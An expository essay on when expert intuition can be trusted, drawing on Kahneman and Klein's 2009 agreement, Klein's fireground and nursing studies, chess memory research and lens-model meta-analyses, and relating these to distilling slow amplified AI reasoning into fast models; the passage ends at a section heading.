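# When expert intuition can be trusted, and what this implies for distilled AI models

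## The debate over expert intuition and its bearing on distilled models

Expert intuition is judgment that comes to an experienced person quickly, without step-by-step reasoning and often without their being able to say what prompted it, as when a nurse senses that an infant is ill or a chess master sees a promising move. Two groups of psychologists have studied such judgments, and for decades they reached opposite conclusions. Researchers in naturalistic decision making, the tradition Gary Klein leads, study how experienced people decide in real working conditions and tend to come away impressed. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began the heuristics and biases tradition in 1969 to study systematic errors in intuitive judgment, and its researchers tend to be sceptical. In 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a joint paper by Kahneman and Klein, concluded that whether a professional's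 intuition deserves trust depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a proper chance to learn its regularities.

A similar question has since come up in artificial intelligence. Developers can train a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower, more careful process, so that it gives immediately what the process took hours to work out. There are decades of evidence on whether to trust a fire chief's hunch, but the question of whether to trust the model's quick answer is newer.

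### The fire chief and the officer candidates

Klein came to the subject through applied work. He joined an Air Force laboratory in 1974, where he worked on training pilots in simulators, and left four years later to start his own research company. In 1984 the Army Research Institute asked for proposals on how people make life-and-death decisions under extreme time pressure. Klein (2011) recalled in *Insight* that everything he had read implied nobody could make a good decision in under half an hour, yet people plainly did. His team decided to interview firefighters. The first, whom Klein interviewed for practice, had 16 years in the job and could not remember ever making a decision. He said he just followed procedures. When Klein asked to see the manual, the firefighter told him "You just know" and explained that nobody had written one.

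Another officer told Klein about a kitchen fire that he considered ordinary and said had involved no decisions. He had sent his crew into the house with a hose. Klein asked why he had not kept everyone outside and sprayed through a back window. The officer said that would push the fire further into the house, so crews go in and drive it out unless another building is close enough to catch fire. He had chosen between two options with reasons for each, but after twenty years he no longer noticed that he was making a choice.

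The full study, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, bore this out. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points, or moments when the officer could have done something else. Officers weighed two or more options against each other at fewer than 12% of these. At 127 of them, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what it called for. Officers deliberated when they lacked relevant experience. Eight of the 18 deliberated decisions came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local crews had handled.

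The study is good evidence that experienced people act on recognition, but it provides little evidence about how often they are right. The researchers had expected commanders to compare a pair of options, and their interviewers probed first for rules and deliberate comparison, settling for another description only when that failed, so they did not simply find what they were looking for. However, the accounts are recollections, a few of them more than five years old, and the team never formally tested whether two coders would classify the same decision alike. The officers usually could not name an alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a novice might have tried and sometimes had to suggest options themselves. The largest limitation, which Klein and colleagues state openly, is that they studied how officers decided, not whether they decided correctly, and in some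 cases the researchers noticed errors of judgment.

Kahneman had the opposite introduction to the subject. In the mid-1950s, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he helped pick candidates for officer training. Kahneman (2011), in *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, described the main test. Eight strangers, with their insignia removed, had to get themselves and a long log over a wall about six feet high. Neither the men nor the log could touch the wall, the log could not touch the ground, and any slip meant starting again. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who sulked after a rebuff and who berated the man who had ruined the attempt. They felt that the stress revealed each man's true nature, and they graded him with complete confidence.

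Every few months the two psychologists could compare their grades with the officer-school commanders' opinions of the same men. Their forecasts were only slightly better than blind guesses. This depressed them for a while but changed nothing. Within minutes of watching the next group of candidates pick up the log, they were as sure as ever. Kahneman called this experience the illusion of validity.

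While serving in the same unit, Kahneman read Paul Meehl's 1954 book, which compared clinicians' forecasts with simple statistical formulas and found that the clinicians mostly did worse. The book helped him make sense of what had happened at the wall. His first study with Tversky, in 1969, tested a more sophisticated group. They asked methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would want for various experiments. The experts followed their intuitions, broke rules they certainly knew, and chose badly. Tversky and Kahneman took this as a sign that faulty statistical intuitions survive both training and experience.

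### Fast and slow thinking, and two ways to grade an expert

Despite their differences, both traditions describe intuition in terms of System 1 and System 2. System 1 covers mental operations that are automatic, involuntary and almost effortless, such as hearing fatigue in a familiar voice on the phone. System 2 covers controlled, effortful ones, such as multiplying 17 by 24, filling in a tax form or turning left into heavy traffic. System 2 also monitors what System 1 produces, but not reliably. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the price that immediately comes to mind for the ball is ten cents. A few seconds' arithmetic would show that it is five, but about half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard give an intuitive wrong answer, as do up to 90% at somewhat less selective schools. A fire commander uses System 1 when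 a course of action comes to mind, and System 2 when he imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work. Klein dislikes treating the two systems as rivals, because nobody could get through a day on System 2 alone.

Researchers in the two traditions study different kinds of intuition. Klein and his colleagues study skilled intuition, a fast judgment that comes from recognising a learned pattern without being aware of the cues behind it. Kahneman and his colleagues mainly study judgments that come from mental shortcuts, such as answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Both kinds come quickly and without reasons attached, so the person who has one cannot easily tell which it is.

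The two camps also judge expertise by different standards. Chess players have ratings based on wins and losses, but fire captains do not, so naturalistic researchers usually rely on the judgment of colleagues. They consider a captain an expert if others at the station say a fire would have spread less with that captain in charge instead of another, provided that some evidence of real success supports the consensus. Researchers on heuristics and biases use a much harsher test, comparing the expert with a model that makes the best possible use of the same information. Kahneman and Klein point out that an experienced clinician may predict better than any novice but less accurately than an equation with a few variables. Both camps would accept these facts, but the first would call her an expert and the second would call her performance suboptimal.

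Neither standard is reliable in every field. Peer judgment is not much use in a profession where nobody has the skill, because the most respected member may only be the luckiest. Comparing experts with a model requires a measurable outcome and many similar cases, and firefighting seldom offers either.

### The 2009 agreement

By then Kahneman firmly disliked the way scholars usually argue, through rounds of critique, reply and rejoinder, which he called "angry science". He preferred that opponents work together on a joint paper or experiment. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he described his work with Klein as the most satisfying collaboration of this kind he had known. He remembered it taking six or seven years. *Conversations With Kahneman*, a memoir Klein wrote after Kahneman's death in March 2024, dates the start to 2004 and puts the active work at about six years. Colleagues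 on both sides objected to the idea. At first each man tried to convert the other, but they soon gave that up. Klein remembers arriving at Kahneman's New York apartment to finish a nearly final draft, and Kahneman opening the door and saying "I am feeling mischievous today", which meant that the manuscript was about to change again.

Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition can develop only if two conditions are met. First, the environment must have high validity, meaning that stable relationships hold between objectively identifiable cues and later events, or between such cues and the outcomes of possible actions. The person need not be able to name the cues. Second, the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn them, which takes prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Where the environment offers valid cues and good feedback, they expect people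 with enough talent to develop skill eventually. Because a confident feeling is an unreliable sign of accuracy, anyone evaluating an intuition should look at the environment and at the judge's history of learning in it.

Klein later described two conditions and Kahneman three, presumably because practice and feedback can be counted as one condition or two. The difference doesn't seem substantive.

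An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. In poker, for example, the better player reliably makes better bets but still loses many hands. Kahneman and Klein judge that medicine and firefighting are practised in environments of fairly high validity, while forecasts of individual share prices and of political events far ahead have close to zero validity. The two formative experiences fit this scheme well. A building about to collapse very probably gives some sign beforehand, and a commander who misreads the sign finds out within minutes. The army psychologists got feedback only months later, and an hour at a wall held little information about how a man would do at officer school, so better feedback would not have helped them.

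Kahneman and Klein credit James Shanteau, Robin Hogarth and David Myers with much of this, and do not present any of it as a discovery. They also do not say how predictable an environment must be, or how much practice an expert needs, before intuition can be trusted. They agree that it can be trusted in firefighting but not in stock picking. That leaves open a wide range of cases in between, which account for most of their continuing disagreement.

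### What they still disagreed about

Kahneman pushed for the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree". Klein called it "somewhat misleading because we disagreed all the time". Kahneman said in the lecture that the most interesting outcome may have been that "we did not really agree". By his account, they had set the boundaries together, but afterwards Klein still admired expert intuition and Kahneman was still a critic of it.

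Some of the disagreement was temperamental. Klein enjoyed stories in which bureaucratic rules lead to stupid mistakes, and Kahneman enjoyed seeing smug experts embarrass themselves. Klein disliked the word "bias" and thought Kahneman's school had neglected how useful mental shortcuts generally are. In the 2009 article, they admit to different hunches about how often professional intuitions lack skill. Their agreement does not resolve this factual question.

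Kahneman and Klein also gave different practical advice in *Strategic decisions*, a joint interview in McKinsey Quarterly the year after their article. Asked about business choices such as acquisitions and entry into new markets, Klein granted that these are not high-validity situations but thought they had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was wary of intuition about any problem that is unique or nearly so, because experts do not know where their expertise stops. Klein wanted checklists for repetitive tasks in predictable settings, such as a pilot's preparations for take-off, but doubted them in more ambiguous settings, where it takes expertise to tell whether a condition on the list has been met. Kahneman thought people needed checklists most in those ambiguous settings, to curb overconfidence.

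Kahneman and Klein also disagreed about when to use intuition. Kahneman advised postponing it as long as possible, because an executive who settles early on a price for a company will give that number too much weight. Klein replied that people use quick first judgments to identify relevant information, and are overwhelmed by information without them. He also worried that techniques for preventing error can get in the way of insight.

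Klein and Kahneman's disagreement was narrower than whether executives should trust their gut. Klein first said in the interview that they should never simply act on a gut feeling, but should treat it as an important data point and then evaluate it deliberately. Kahneman said that under time pressure one has to follow intuition. They agreed on the conditions for trusting intuition but differed over how much to rely on it when those conditions are only partly met, which depends on the consequences of error and delay as much as on psychology.

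### From slow answers to quick ones

Suppose someone has to name the largest risks in a hundred-page engineering design. She asks an AI model several dozen smaller questions, each about one part of the document, instead of reading it all. She follows up on the answers that worry her and writes a conclusion. This is amplification, which means getting better answers from a person or a model by adding time, copies, tools or a breakdown into subquestions. The woman and her many model calls form the slow process. Her question and final answer go into a collection with thousands of other such pairs, and engineers train the model on these pairs to answer such questions directly, in a single call. That step is distillation, and the answers used as training data are the distillation target.

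Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed doing this over and over, under the name of iterated amplification. Call the person H and the model X, and write Amplify^H(X) for H working with several copies of X. The training aims at

X ≈ Amplify^H(X),

where the right-hand side moves as X improves. At the start X answers at random, so the person is effectively alone and can deal only with easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. The person can then hand the easy parts of harder questions to X, which gives slightly better answers to copy, and so on upwards. The scheme works only as long as H and several copies of X together do better than X by itself.

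This approach might work on tasks where nobody can supply or check the right answer directly. Christiano and colleagues mention economic policy, where the results of a decision may take years to appear. But no outside measure of success guides the training. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person splits up questions and combines the partial answers.

Christiano and colleagues ran small experiments on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program standing in for the person. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. The result shows that the training loop can keep improving the model without becoming unstable, at least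 when a correct breakdown is available. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether people can break down interesting real problems in this way.

Some problems may be impossible to break into smaller ones. According to Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the procedure would ideally, with unlimited training, produce a model that answers like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Hubinger notes that the procedure will fall short on hard problems if they need flashes of insight that no such tree can reproduce. Klein had much the same worry about procedures crowding out insight in organisations.

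Distillation also discards the intermediate steps. The subquestions serve to generate the training data, but the finished model may reach its answer in a quite different way, including by rules of thumb applied to the problem as a whole. Like the officer Klein described, who just knew what to do, the model gives a quick answer without the steps that once supported it.

The model's quick answer can stand in for the slow one only if it matches what the slow process would have concluded, on new questions as well as on training questions. If the aim is a true answer and not merely a faster copy, the slow process must also have been right. Because the model learns from that process's conclusions, and not from events themselves as a fire commander does, the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for the expert must also hold, in some form, for the slow process.

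## How experience produces skilled intuition

The psychologist Herbert Simon argued in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." He imagined an excellent cook whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers promptly and says she has no system for working it out, only intuition and experience. Simon thought she had described expertise correctly. In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer.

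On this view, an expert who cannot explain a judgment is like anyone who spots a friend in the street. We know at once who it is, but we don't know which features we recognized, and we couldn't describe them well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out. Simon thought of an expert's memory as a kind of indexed encyclopedia made up of if-then rules. A doctor notices certain symptoms and thinks of a diagnosis, which then brings a treatment to mind. There is nothing magical about such rules, since programmers can write them into a computer.

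Kahneman and Klein both endorsed Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, but only for skilled intuition, not for intuitions that come from mental shortcuts. The word "recognition" also implies that the answer is correct, but a pattern in memory can bring either a right or a wrong answer to mind. People sometimes feel completely confident that they know someone who is actually a stranger.

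### From cue to action

Fires differ, so a commander who recognises the kind of fire in front of him still has to decide whether the usual response will work. Klein and colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model from their fireground interviews to describe how commanders do this, often in less than a minute.

The commander matches what he sees, such as the colour of the smoke, along with his goals and his understanding of what is causing what, to a prototype. This is a familiar type of situation that has formed in his memory from many similar ones. From the prototype, he knows what to expect next and which action is typical. If the match is good, he gives the order. If something about the scene is unusual, he first imagines carrying out the action and looks for where it would go wrong. He adopts the plan if he finds no fault and changes it if he finds one he can fix. Otherwise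 he drops it and considers the next most typical action. He never compares two options side by side.

One of the 32 incidents includes nearly all of these steps. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a road sign after jumping from a highway overpass. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs when their commander arrived. He saw that they first needed to secure her, and he thought of the standard tool, a Kingsley harness. But the harness snaps on from the front, and she was face down. He imagined moving her into position and realised that this would endanger her and the crew. Attaching it from behind would severely strain her back. He rejected the harness and considered the next standard item, a Howd strap, which also goes on from the front. He couldn't think of another way to use the strap that was simple enough to guide his crew through.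 Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It goes on easily from behind and has only one buckle, so he called for it. All this took less than a minute.

The rescue nearly failed anyway. While the crew fumbled with an extra strap, the woman began to roll off the support, and the commander ordered them to guide her down to a second crew on a ladder below. Ladder belts are made to fit sturdy firefighters in heavy coats, and she was slender, so she slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of the second crew. The commander realised only afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists. Firefighters no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool, and it had not occurred to him. The model explains this mistake as well as the speed of his decision. Someone who takes the first workable option will miss better ones that come to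 mind later or not at all, and a mental simulation contains only the details that the person thinks to include.

The expectations that come with a prototype can be as useful as the action it suggests. In another incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and directed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming intensely hot and very quiet. He didn't understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source of the fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, noise and effect of the water didn't fit the usual pattern of a house fire, even though he couldn't explain why.

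Klein and colleagues found only three decisions that involved a specific memory, although they had expected officers to reason from particular fires they remembered. In one, a commander noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, the officers' memories of many similar fires seemed to have merged into a general sense of what is typical. This would help explain why they found it so hard to give reasons for their decisions.

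According to the *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* page on Gary Klein's website, the model's most important claim is that an experienced person's first idea can already be plausible. If the first option were usually poor, considering options one at a time would often lead quickly to bad decisions. The fireground study could not test the claim because nobody graded the options. Chess allows a much better test because strong players can grade individual moves.

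### What chess masters see

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players think. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that he found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters may even have considered fewer possibilities, but they considered the right moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones.

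De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters and grandmasters typically replaced 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly, and weaker players did much worse. When the pieces were placed at random, the masters lost their advantage. They must have been seeing structure in the real positions, since they did not have better memories in general.

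Chase and Simon repeated the experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After looking for five seconds at a middle-game position with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. On random boards all three did worse than the beginner had done on real ones, and playing strength made no difference. The master complained that some of the real positions looked "unreasonable" or came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine new positions without this problem, he placed 81% of the pieces correctly.

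To find out what the players were seeing, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between pieces as each player rebuilt the board. They treated pieces placed within two seconds of each other as one chunk, a familiar group that the player remembers as a unit. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three common types, such as a chain of pawns or a king in its usual castled position. His chunks were larger than the other players', as the theory predicted, but he also recalled more of them, which the theory did not predict.

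The 1973 study tested only three players, one of them a master. A later replication, *Expert Chess Memory*, confirmed that chunks are psychologically real but found that masters used substantially larger ones than the 1973 master did. Later work also corrected the random-board result, finding that stronger players do remember random positions somewhat better. The basic finding, that skill greatly improves memory for meaningful positions, has held up well.

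Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. In *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (1996), Gobet and Simon describe the usual figure of 50,000 as an order-of-magnitude estimate, similar to the number of words a college-educated person knows. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that the number could be halved if players use the same pattern for white and black pieces, and reduced further if they use it wherever it appears on the board.

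Gobet and Simon tested whether chunks include location by showing mirror images of real chess positions to a computer simulation and to 25 players. A mirror image keeps every relation of attack and defence between pieces but moves the pieces to different squares. If chunks stored only relations, reflection should not affect recall. In the simulation, which stored patterns together with their locations, recall fell from about 65% to 53% when left and right were swapped. The human players also remembered reflected positions less well. This suggests that chunks are tied to particular squares, in which case a master needs a great many of them. I take the figure of 50,000 as a rough indication of scale.

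Remembering a position is different from finding a good move in it. *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) tested the model's main claim more directly by examining the first moves that came to players' minds. These were better than randomly chosen legal moves. This is a weak test, since many legal moves are terrible, but the model only requires the first option to be plausible, not the best available. Simon also noted that a master playing many weaker opponents at once moves quickly and hardly looks ahead, yet plays only a little worse than in a tournament. Recognition seems to account for much of a master's strength, although analysis still adds something.

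### The nurses who could not say how they knew

Experts in a hospital may be unable to list the cues they use, whereas in chess all the cues are on the board. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein report that the nurses could not at first describe how they did it. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter then went through specific incidents with them and identified a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

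The nurses' head start could matter a great deal. The standard test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a blood culture, and the *Early Onset Sepsis Guideline 2026* gives the median time for a newborn's culture to turn positive as about 21 hours, based on 437 positive cultures. But because the test takes this long, a nurse can suspect sepsis before the result arrives even if her judgment is no more accurate than the test.

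The researchers' technique belongs to cognitive task analysis, a family of semi-structured interview methods for finding the cues and strategies behind skilled judgment. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same approach to study how nurses detect necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that killed 20% to 40% of the infants who developed it. She asked each nurse to recall a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected the disease. Together they drew up a timeline and went through what the nurse had noticed and thought at each point. Militello then asked for a case in which the nurse had wrongly suspected the disease and one in which the nurse had missed it.

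Nursing textbooks at the time often listed the signs of the disease without separating early signs from late ones. The nurses understood the signs in a much more useful way. A slightly swollen belly or undigested milk in the stomach means little by itself, because nearly every infant in intensive care shows such signs at some point. One or two of them would make an experienced nurse watch more closely and check the chart for other explanations. If signs of infection also appeared, such as a change in colour or activity, the nurse would usually alert a doctor, who could stop the feeds. A hard or discoloured abdomen needed immediate attention. This fits the recognition model well, because the nurses responded to a pattern and to what they expected next, rather than to any single sign.

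Militello's comparison between nurses fits the model less well. She interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses, whom their managers had nominated as experts in assessing patients, and five with only one to three years in intensive care. To her surprise, the two groups described much the same strategies. She suggested that two years might be long enough to learn them. Five nurses are too few to settle this, and the interviews may instead have mainly brought out what nurses on a ward teach each other. In that case, the method would describe the profession's common knowledge well but miss whatever makes the best nurses better than the rest.

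### How often were they right?

The interviews with firefighters and nurses can't answer this question. A nurse may remember one infant whose swollen belly turned out to be serious and forget twenty whose swollen bellies were harmless. To measure her accuracy, researchers would have to record her suspicions about every infant in her care as they arose, then compare them with what happened later. Asking for mistaken hunches, as Militello did, is better than collecting only success stories, but one example of each kind doesn't show how common each kind is.

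The way the experts were chosen does not show that their judgments were accurate either. Some fire departments picked the officers whom Klein's team could interview, and hospital managers picked Militello's experts. According to the grant abstract for the earlier nursing research, in the Grantome database, experienced and novice nurses would evaluate the validity of the results. But colleagues who share a mistaken belief will also agree with each other, so their agreement does not show that they are right.

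An older objection also applies to asking people how they think. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued from laboratory experiments that people are often unaware of what influenced their responses and explain them inaccurately. Klein and colleagues replied that they had asked officers what they saw, heard and thought at a particular moment, rather than simply why they did something. Such questions rely more on memory than on theory. When presented with alternatives they might have considered, the officers firmly insisted that they had not. Klein and colleagues accepted that the recollections could still be wrong, and offered them as a source of hypotheses rather than as firm evidence for the model.

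Naturalistic researchers reply to the criticism about accuracy that they want to find out what skilled people notice, so that others can learn it. For this they need people who are clearly better than their colleagues, but they don't need to know those people's error rates. The right decision in the field is also often hard to identify, because nobody sees how the fire would have gone under a different plan. Marvin Cohen questioned how researchers identify decision errors in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993), a collection edited by Klein and colleagues. Naturalistic researchers have also studied failures. For example, they investigated how the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, came to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

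I think this is a good defence of the interviews as a way of discovering cues, but a much weaker reason to trust the people interviewed. Once an interview has turned a hunch into a list of cues, other people can test the list. Crandall and a colleague confirmed the infection findings with nurses at a different hospital and used them to create a training programme for new nurses. A stricter test would use the medical records of infants who did and did not become ill, rather than nurses' beliefs, to check whether the cues predict infection.

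### Why recognition requires two conditions

If skilled intuition is recognition, it requires something to recognise and a person who has learned to recognise it. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition follow from this.

First, the environment must contain valid cues. If infants who were about to fall ill looked and behaved exactly like the others, no nurse could pick them out, however experienced she was. A small child who can't explain the difference between a dog and a cat can still tell them apart, but only because they look different. The chess master lost his advantage on the random boards because they no longer contained the patterns he had learned.

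Second, the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn the cues. At a fire in a plastics factory, a commander Klein studied went up to check a report that the roof felt spongy. He agreed that it did, ordered his men off, and concluded that the fire was probably burning directly below. To an inexperienced firefighter, any roof can feel spongy. Klein and colleagues thought that people could learn the difference only by walking on both sound and weakened roofs, not from a description.

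This second condition was not met at the oil pumping station, where the local chiefs had no experience with burning oil tanks. They spent two days trying to work out what to do. "Our heads were like stone," one commander said. They eventually brought in consultants who had dealt with fires of that size, and the consultants immediately saw what was needed. The scene therefore contained usable cues, but the chiefs had not had the chance to learn them.

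Experience in a related field can be worse than none. Some signs of infection in newborns are the opposite of those in adults, so a nurse with twenty years' experience on an adult ward might recognise a familiar pattern in a sick infant and be falsely reassured. Her intuition would rest on cues that are valid for adults but not for newborns.

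## Predictable environments and how predictability is measured

How good a cue is depends on what it is meant to predict and where it is used. A cue that is valid on an adult ward, for example, can mislead in a nursery. Kahneman and Klein accordingly treat validity as a feature of the environment, not of the judge, and describe it as "the causal and statistical structure of the relevant environment". Environmental validity is how well the available cues could predict the outcome if someone used them perfectly, whether or not anyone does. It rests on stable relationships between cues and outcomes.

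A poker hand shows how an environment can be valid but still uncertain. Suppose a player holds two hearts, two of the four cards face up on the table are hearts, and one card is still to come. Nine of the 46 cards she hasn't seen are hearts, so her chance of completing a flush is about 20%. Staying in costs her $10, and she will win the $100 pot only if the heart comes. She should call, because the bet earns her about $11.50 on average. But she will lose her $10 about four times out of five, and anyone who watched a single hand would probably think she had played it badly. The number of hearts she can see barely helps her predict the next card, but it has a stable relationship to the value of the bet.

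Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class as poker, and they think learning poker is much the same challenge as learning chess. Picking individual stocks is different because if investors could tell from public information that a share was about to rise, they would already have bought it and pushed up the price, so there is no stable relationship to learn.

### The lens model

Poker players can calculate their odds, but nobody can do the same for a sick infant or a job applicant. Psychologists estimate predictability in such cases with a method that goes back to Egon Brunswik, who studied perception in the 1930s and thought psychologists should describe the environment as carefully as they describe the person. In his lens model, published in 1952, cues stand between the outcome and the judgment as a lens stands between an object and its image. Each cue is more or less closely related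 to the outcome, and the judge relies on it more or less heavily. The judge is accurate to the extent that this reliance matches how closely the cues are related to the outcome.

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) collects studies that apply this model. In one, by Cooksey, Freebody and Davidson, 20 teachers read profiles of 118 kindergarten children. Each profile contained five pieces of information, such as the family's socio-economic status. The teachers used this information to predict each child's scores on two reading tests at the end of the year.

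A researcher analyses data like these with two regressions. The first finds the weighted sum of the five cues that comes closest to the children's actual scores. The second finds the weighted sum of the same cues that comes closest to a teacher's predictions. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker showed how the results fit together:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

The subscript e stands for the environment and s for the subject, who is the judge. All five quantities are correlations, so 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

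- r_a, or achievement, is the correlation between the teacher's predictions and the actual scores. It measures her accuracy.
- R_e, or environmental predictability, is the correlation between the actual scores and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
- R_s, or consistency, is the correlation between the teacher's predictions and the weighted sum that best describes them. It falls if she weighs the same facts differently from one child to the next.
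- G, or matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if she relies on the cues in roughly the proportions that really predict reading scores.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the teacher picks up something real that the weighted sums miss, such as a cue the researcher left out or two cues that matter only in combination.

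The square roots limit how much C can add, because the better the weighted sums fit, the less remains for the teacher to pick up in other ways.

Across the two reading tests, the teachers' matching averaged 0.89, their consistency 0.92, and the predictability of the scores 0.68. The product of these is 0.56, close to their actual achievement of 0.57. The teachers therefore had little left to learn about these five cues. A teacher with ideal weights and perfect consistency would still have reached only 0.68, because the rest of the variation in reading scores came from things the weighted sum did not capture.

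### The same skill in two environments

A hypothetical judge has matching of 0.95 and consistency of 0.90. If C is zero, only the first half of the equation matters, so in an environment with predictability of 0.90, her achievement is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.77. If predictability is 0.30, it falls to about 0.26.

If judgments and outcomes both follow bell curves, a judge with an achievement of 0.77 in the predictable environment will correctly pick the higher of two cases about 78% of the time. With the same skill in the less predictable environment, her achievement is 0.26 and she will be right about 58% of the time. A much worse judge, whose matching and consistency multiply to only 0.29, would also achieve 0.26 in the predictable environment. We therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a judge is bad or is good at a nearly impossible task.

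Weather forecasting is a real example. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, 1997) compared forecasts of temperature with forecasts of rain and snow. The tasks differed much more than the forecasters did, and a task's predictability was an excellent indicator of how accurate its forecasts would be. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the four forecasters in this study, two of them students, achieved 0.96 for temperature but only 0.71 to 0.74 for precipitation. The forecasters did about as well as a linear regression model, so a better forecaster might not have improved much on them. In a separate study, seven meteorologists who judged the probability of hail from radar scans achieved 0.43. This lower figure probably reflects a less predictable task rather than less skilled meteorologists.

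R_e differs slightly from validity in Kahneman and Klein's sense. They require a stable relationship between cues and outcomes, and R_e also depends on how strong that relationship is. A poker player might know her exact chance of winning every hand, with chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Her estimates would still have a correlation of only about 0.58 with her actual wins and losses. If a researcher replayed each hand thousands of times and used the share of wins as the outcome, the correlation would be almost perfect. A low R_e may therefore mean that the cues are poor, or that the cues are good but the researcher is scoring single results that depend partly on chance.

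### Do people become more skilled where outcomes are more predictable?

It follows from the equation, without any need for an experiment, that achievement cannot exceed R_e when C is zero. Kahneman and Klein also make an empirical claim, that people develop skilled intuition only in environments of high validity. If this is right, one might expect judges to match the cues better and apply their knowledge more consistently in more predictable environments.

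*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined data from 78 papers, written between 1954 and 2006, that reported the terms of Tucker's equation. The papers covered 259 tasks, or "environments", about four-fifths of them laboratory tasks. On average, 19 people took part in each task and made 88 judgments apiece. The total was almost 320,000 judgments. Karelaia and Hogarth used the average for each environment because few papers reported results for individual people.

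Mean achievement was 0.55, which by the same conversion as before corresponds to correctly picking the higher of two cases about 69% of the time. Achievement varied widely, from just below zero to a perfect 1. The other means were 0.81 for matching, 0.79 for predictability, 0.80 for consistency and 0.05 for C.

Predictability was almost unrelated to skill, with a correlation of 0.08 with consistency and about zero with matching. People used the cues about as well in noisy environments as in predictable ones. They were still less accurate in the noisy ones, as the equation requires. But matching explained much more of the variation in accuracy than predictability did. These figures come from the working paper. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers and reaches the same conclusion about noisy and predictable environments.

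This result is awkward for Kahneman and Klein, but less so than it first appears, because most of these experiments left out the hardest part of the learning. The researchers chose two or three relevant cues, usually unrelated to one another, and presented their values, so the participants only had to learn how much weight to give each cue. A new nurse in intensive care has to discover which of a hundred things about an infant are worth noticing, and a weak relationship is presumably much harder to discover than to weigh once it has been pointed out.

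The studies also include few of the unpredictable environments that Kahneman and Klein worry about most. Mean predictability was 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so most of the tasks were at least moderately predictable. A flat relationship between 0.6 and 1 is weak evidence about what happens near zero, because at zero there are no correct weights for anyone to match.

The 48 field studies, in which people made more realistic judgments, partly support Kahneman and Klein. In the 45 of these environments with the necessary data, predictability correlated 0.52 with consistency and 0.35 with the product of matching and consistency. Its correlation with matching alone was 0.22, which was not statistically significant, but with so few environments the true figure could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to almost 0.5. In the field studies, people in more predictable environments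 were therefore more consistent, but it is unclear whether they also knew more about which cues mattered.

Even the correlation with consistency may be partly a statistical artefact. A regression with many cues and few cases will fit well even if the cues are useless, because its weights can fit chance patterns in the data. This inflates estimates of both predictability and consistency. If some field studies used many more cues per case than others, that alone would make the two measures correlate. The field environments also differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that predictability caused the consistency.

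The meta-analysis supports a more modest version of Kahneman and Klein's condition. There must be something to learn, and noise limits how accurate even a very good judge can be. But in the environments researchers have mostly studied, there is little sign that people stop learning simply because outcomes become less predictable. A judge who is often wrong in a noisy environment may be making nearly the best possible use of the cues. But for anyone deciding whether to rely on her judgment, the low limit on her accuracy matters more than her skill.

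### Differences between professions

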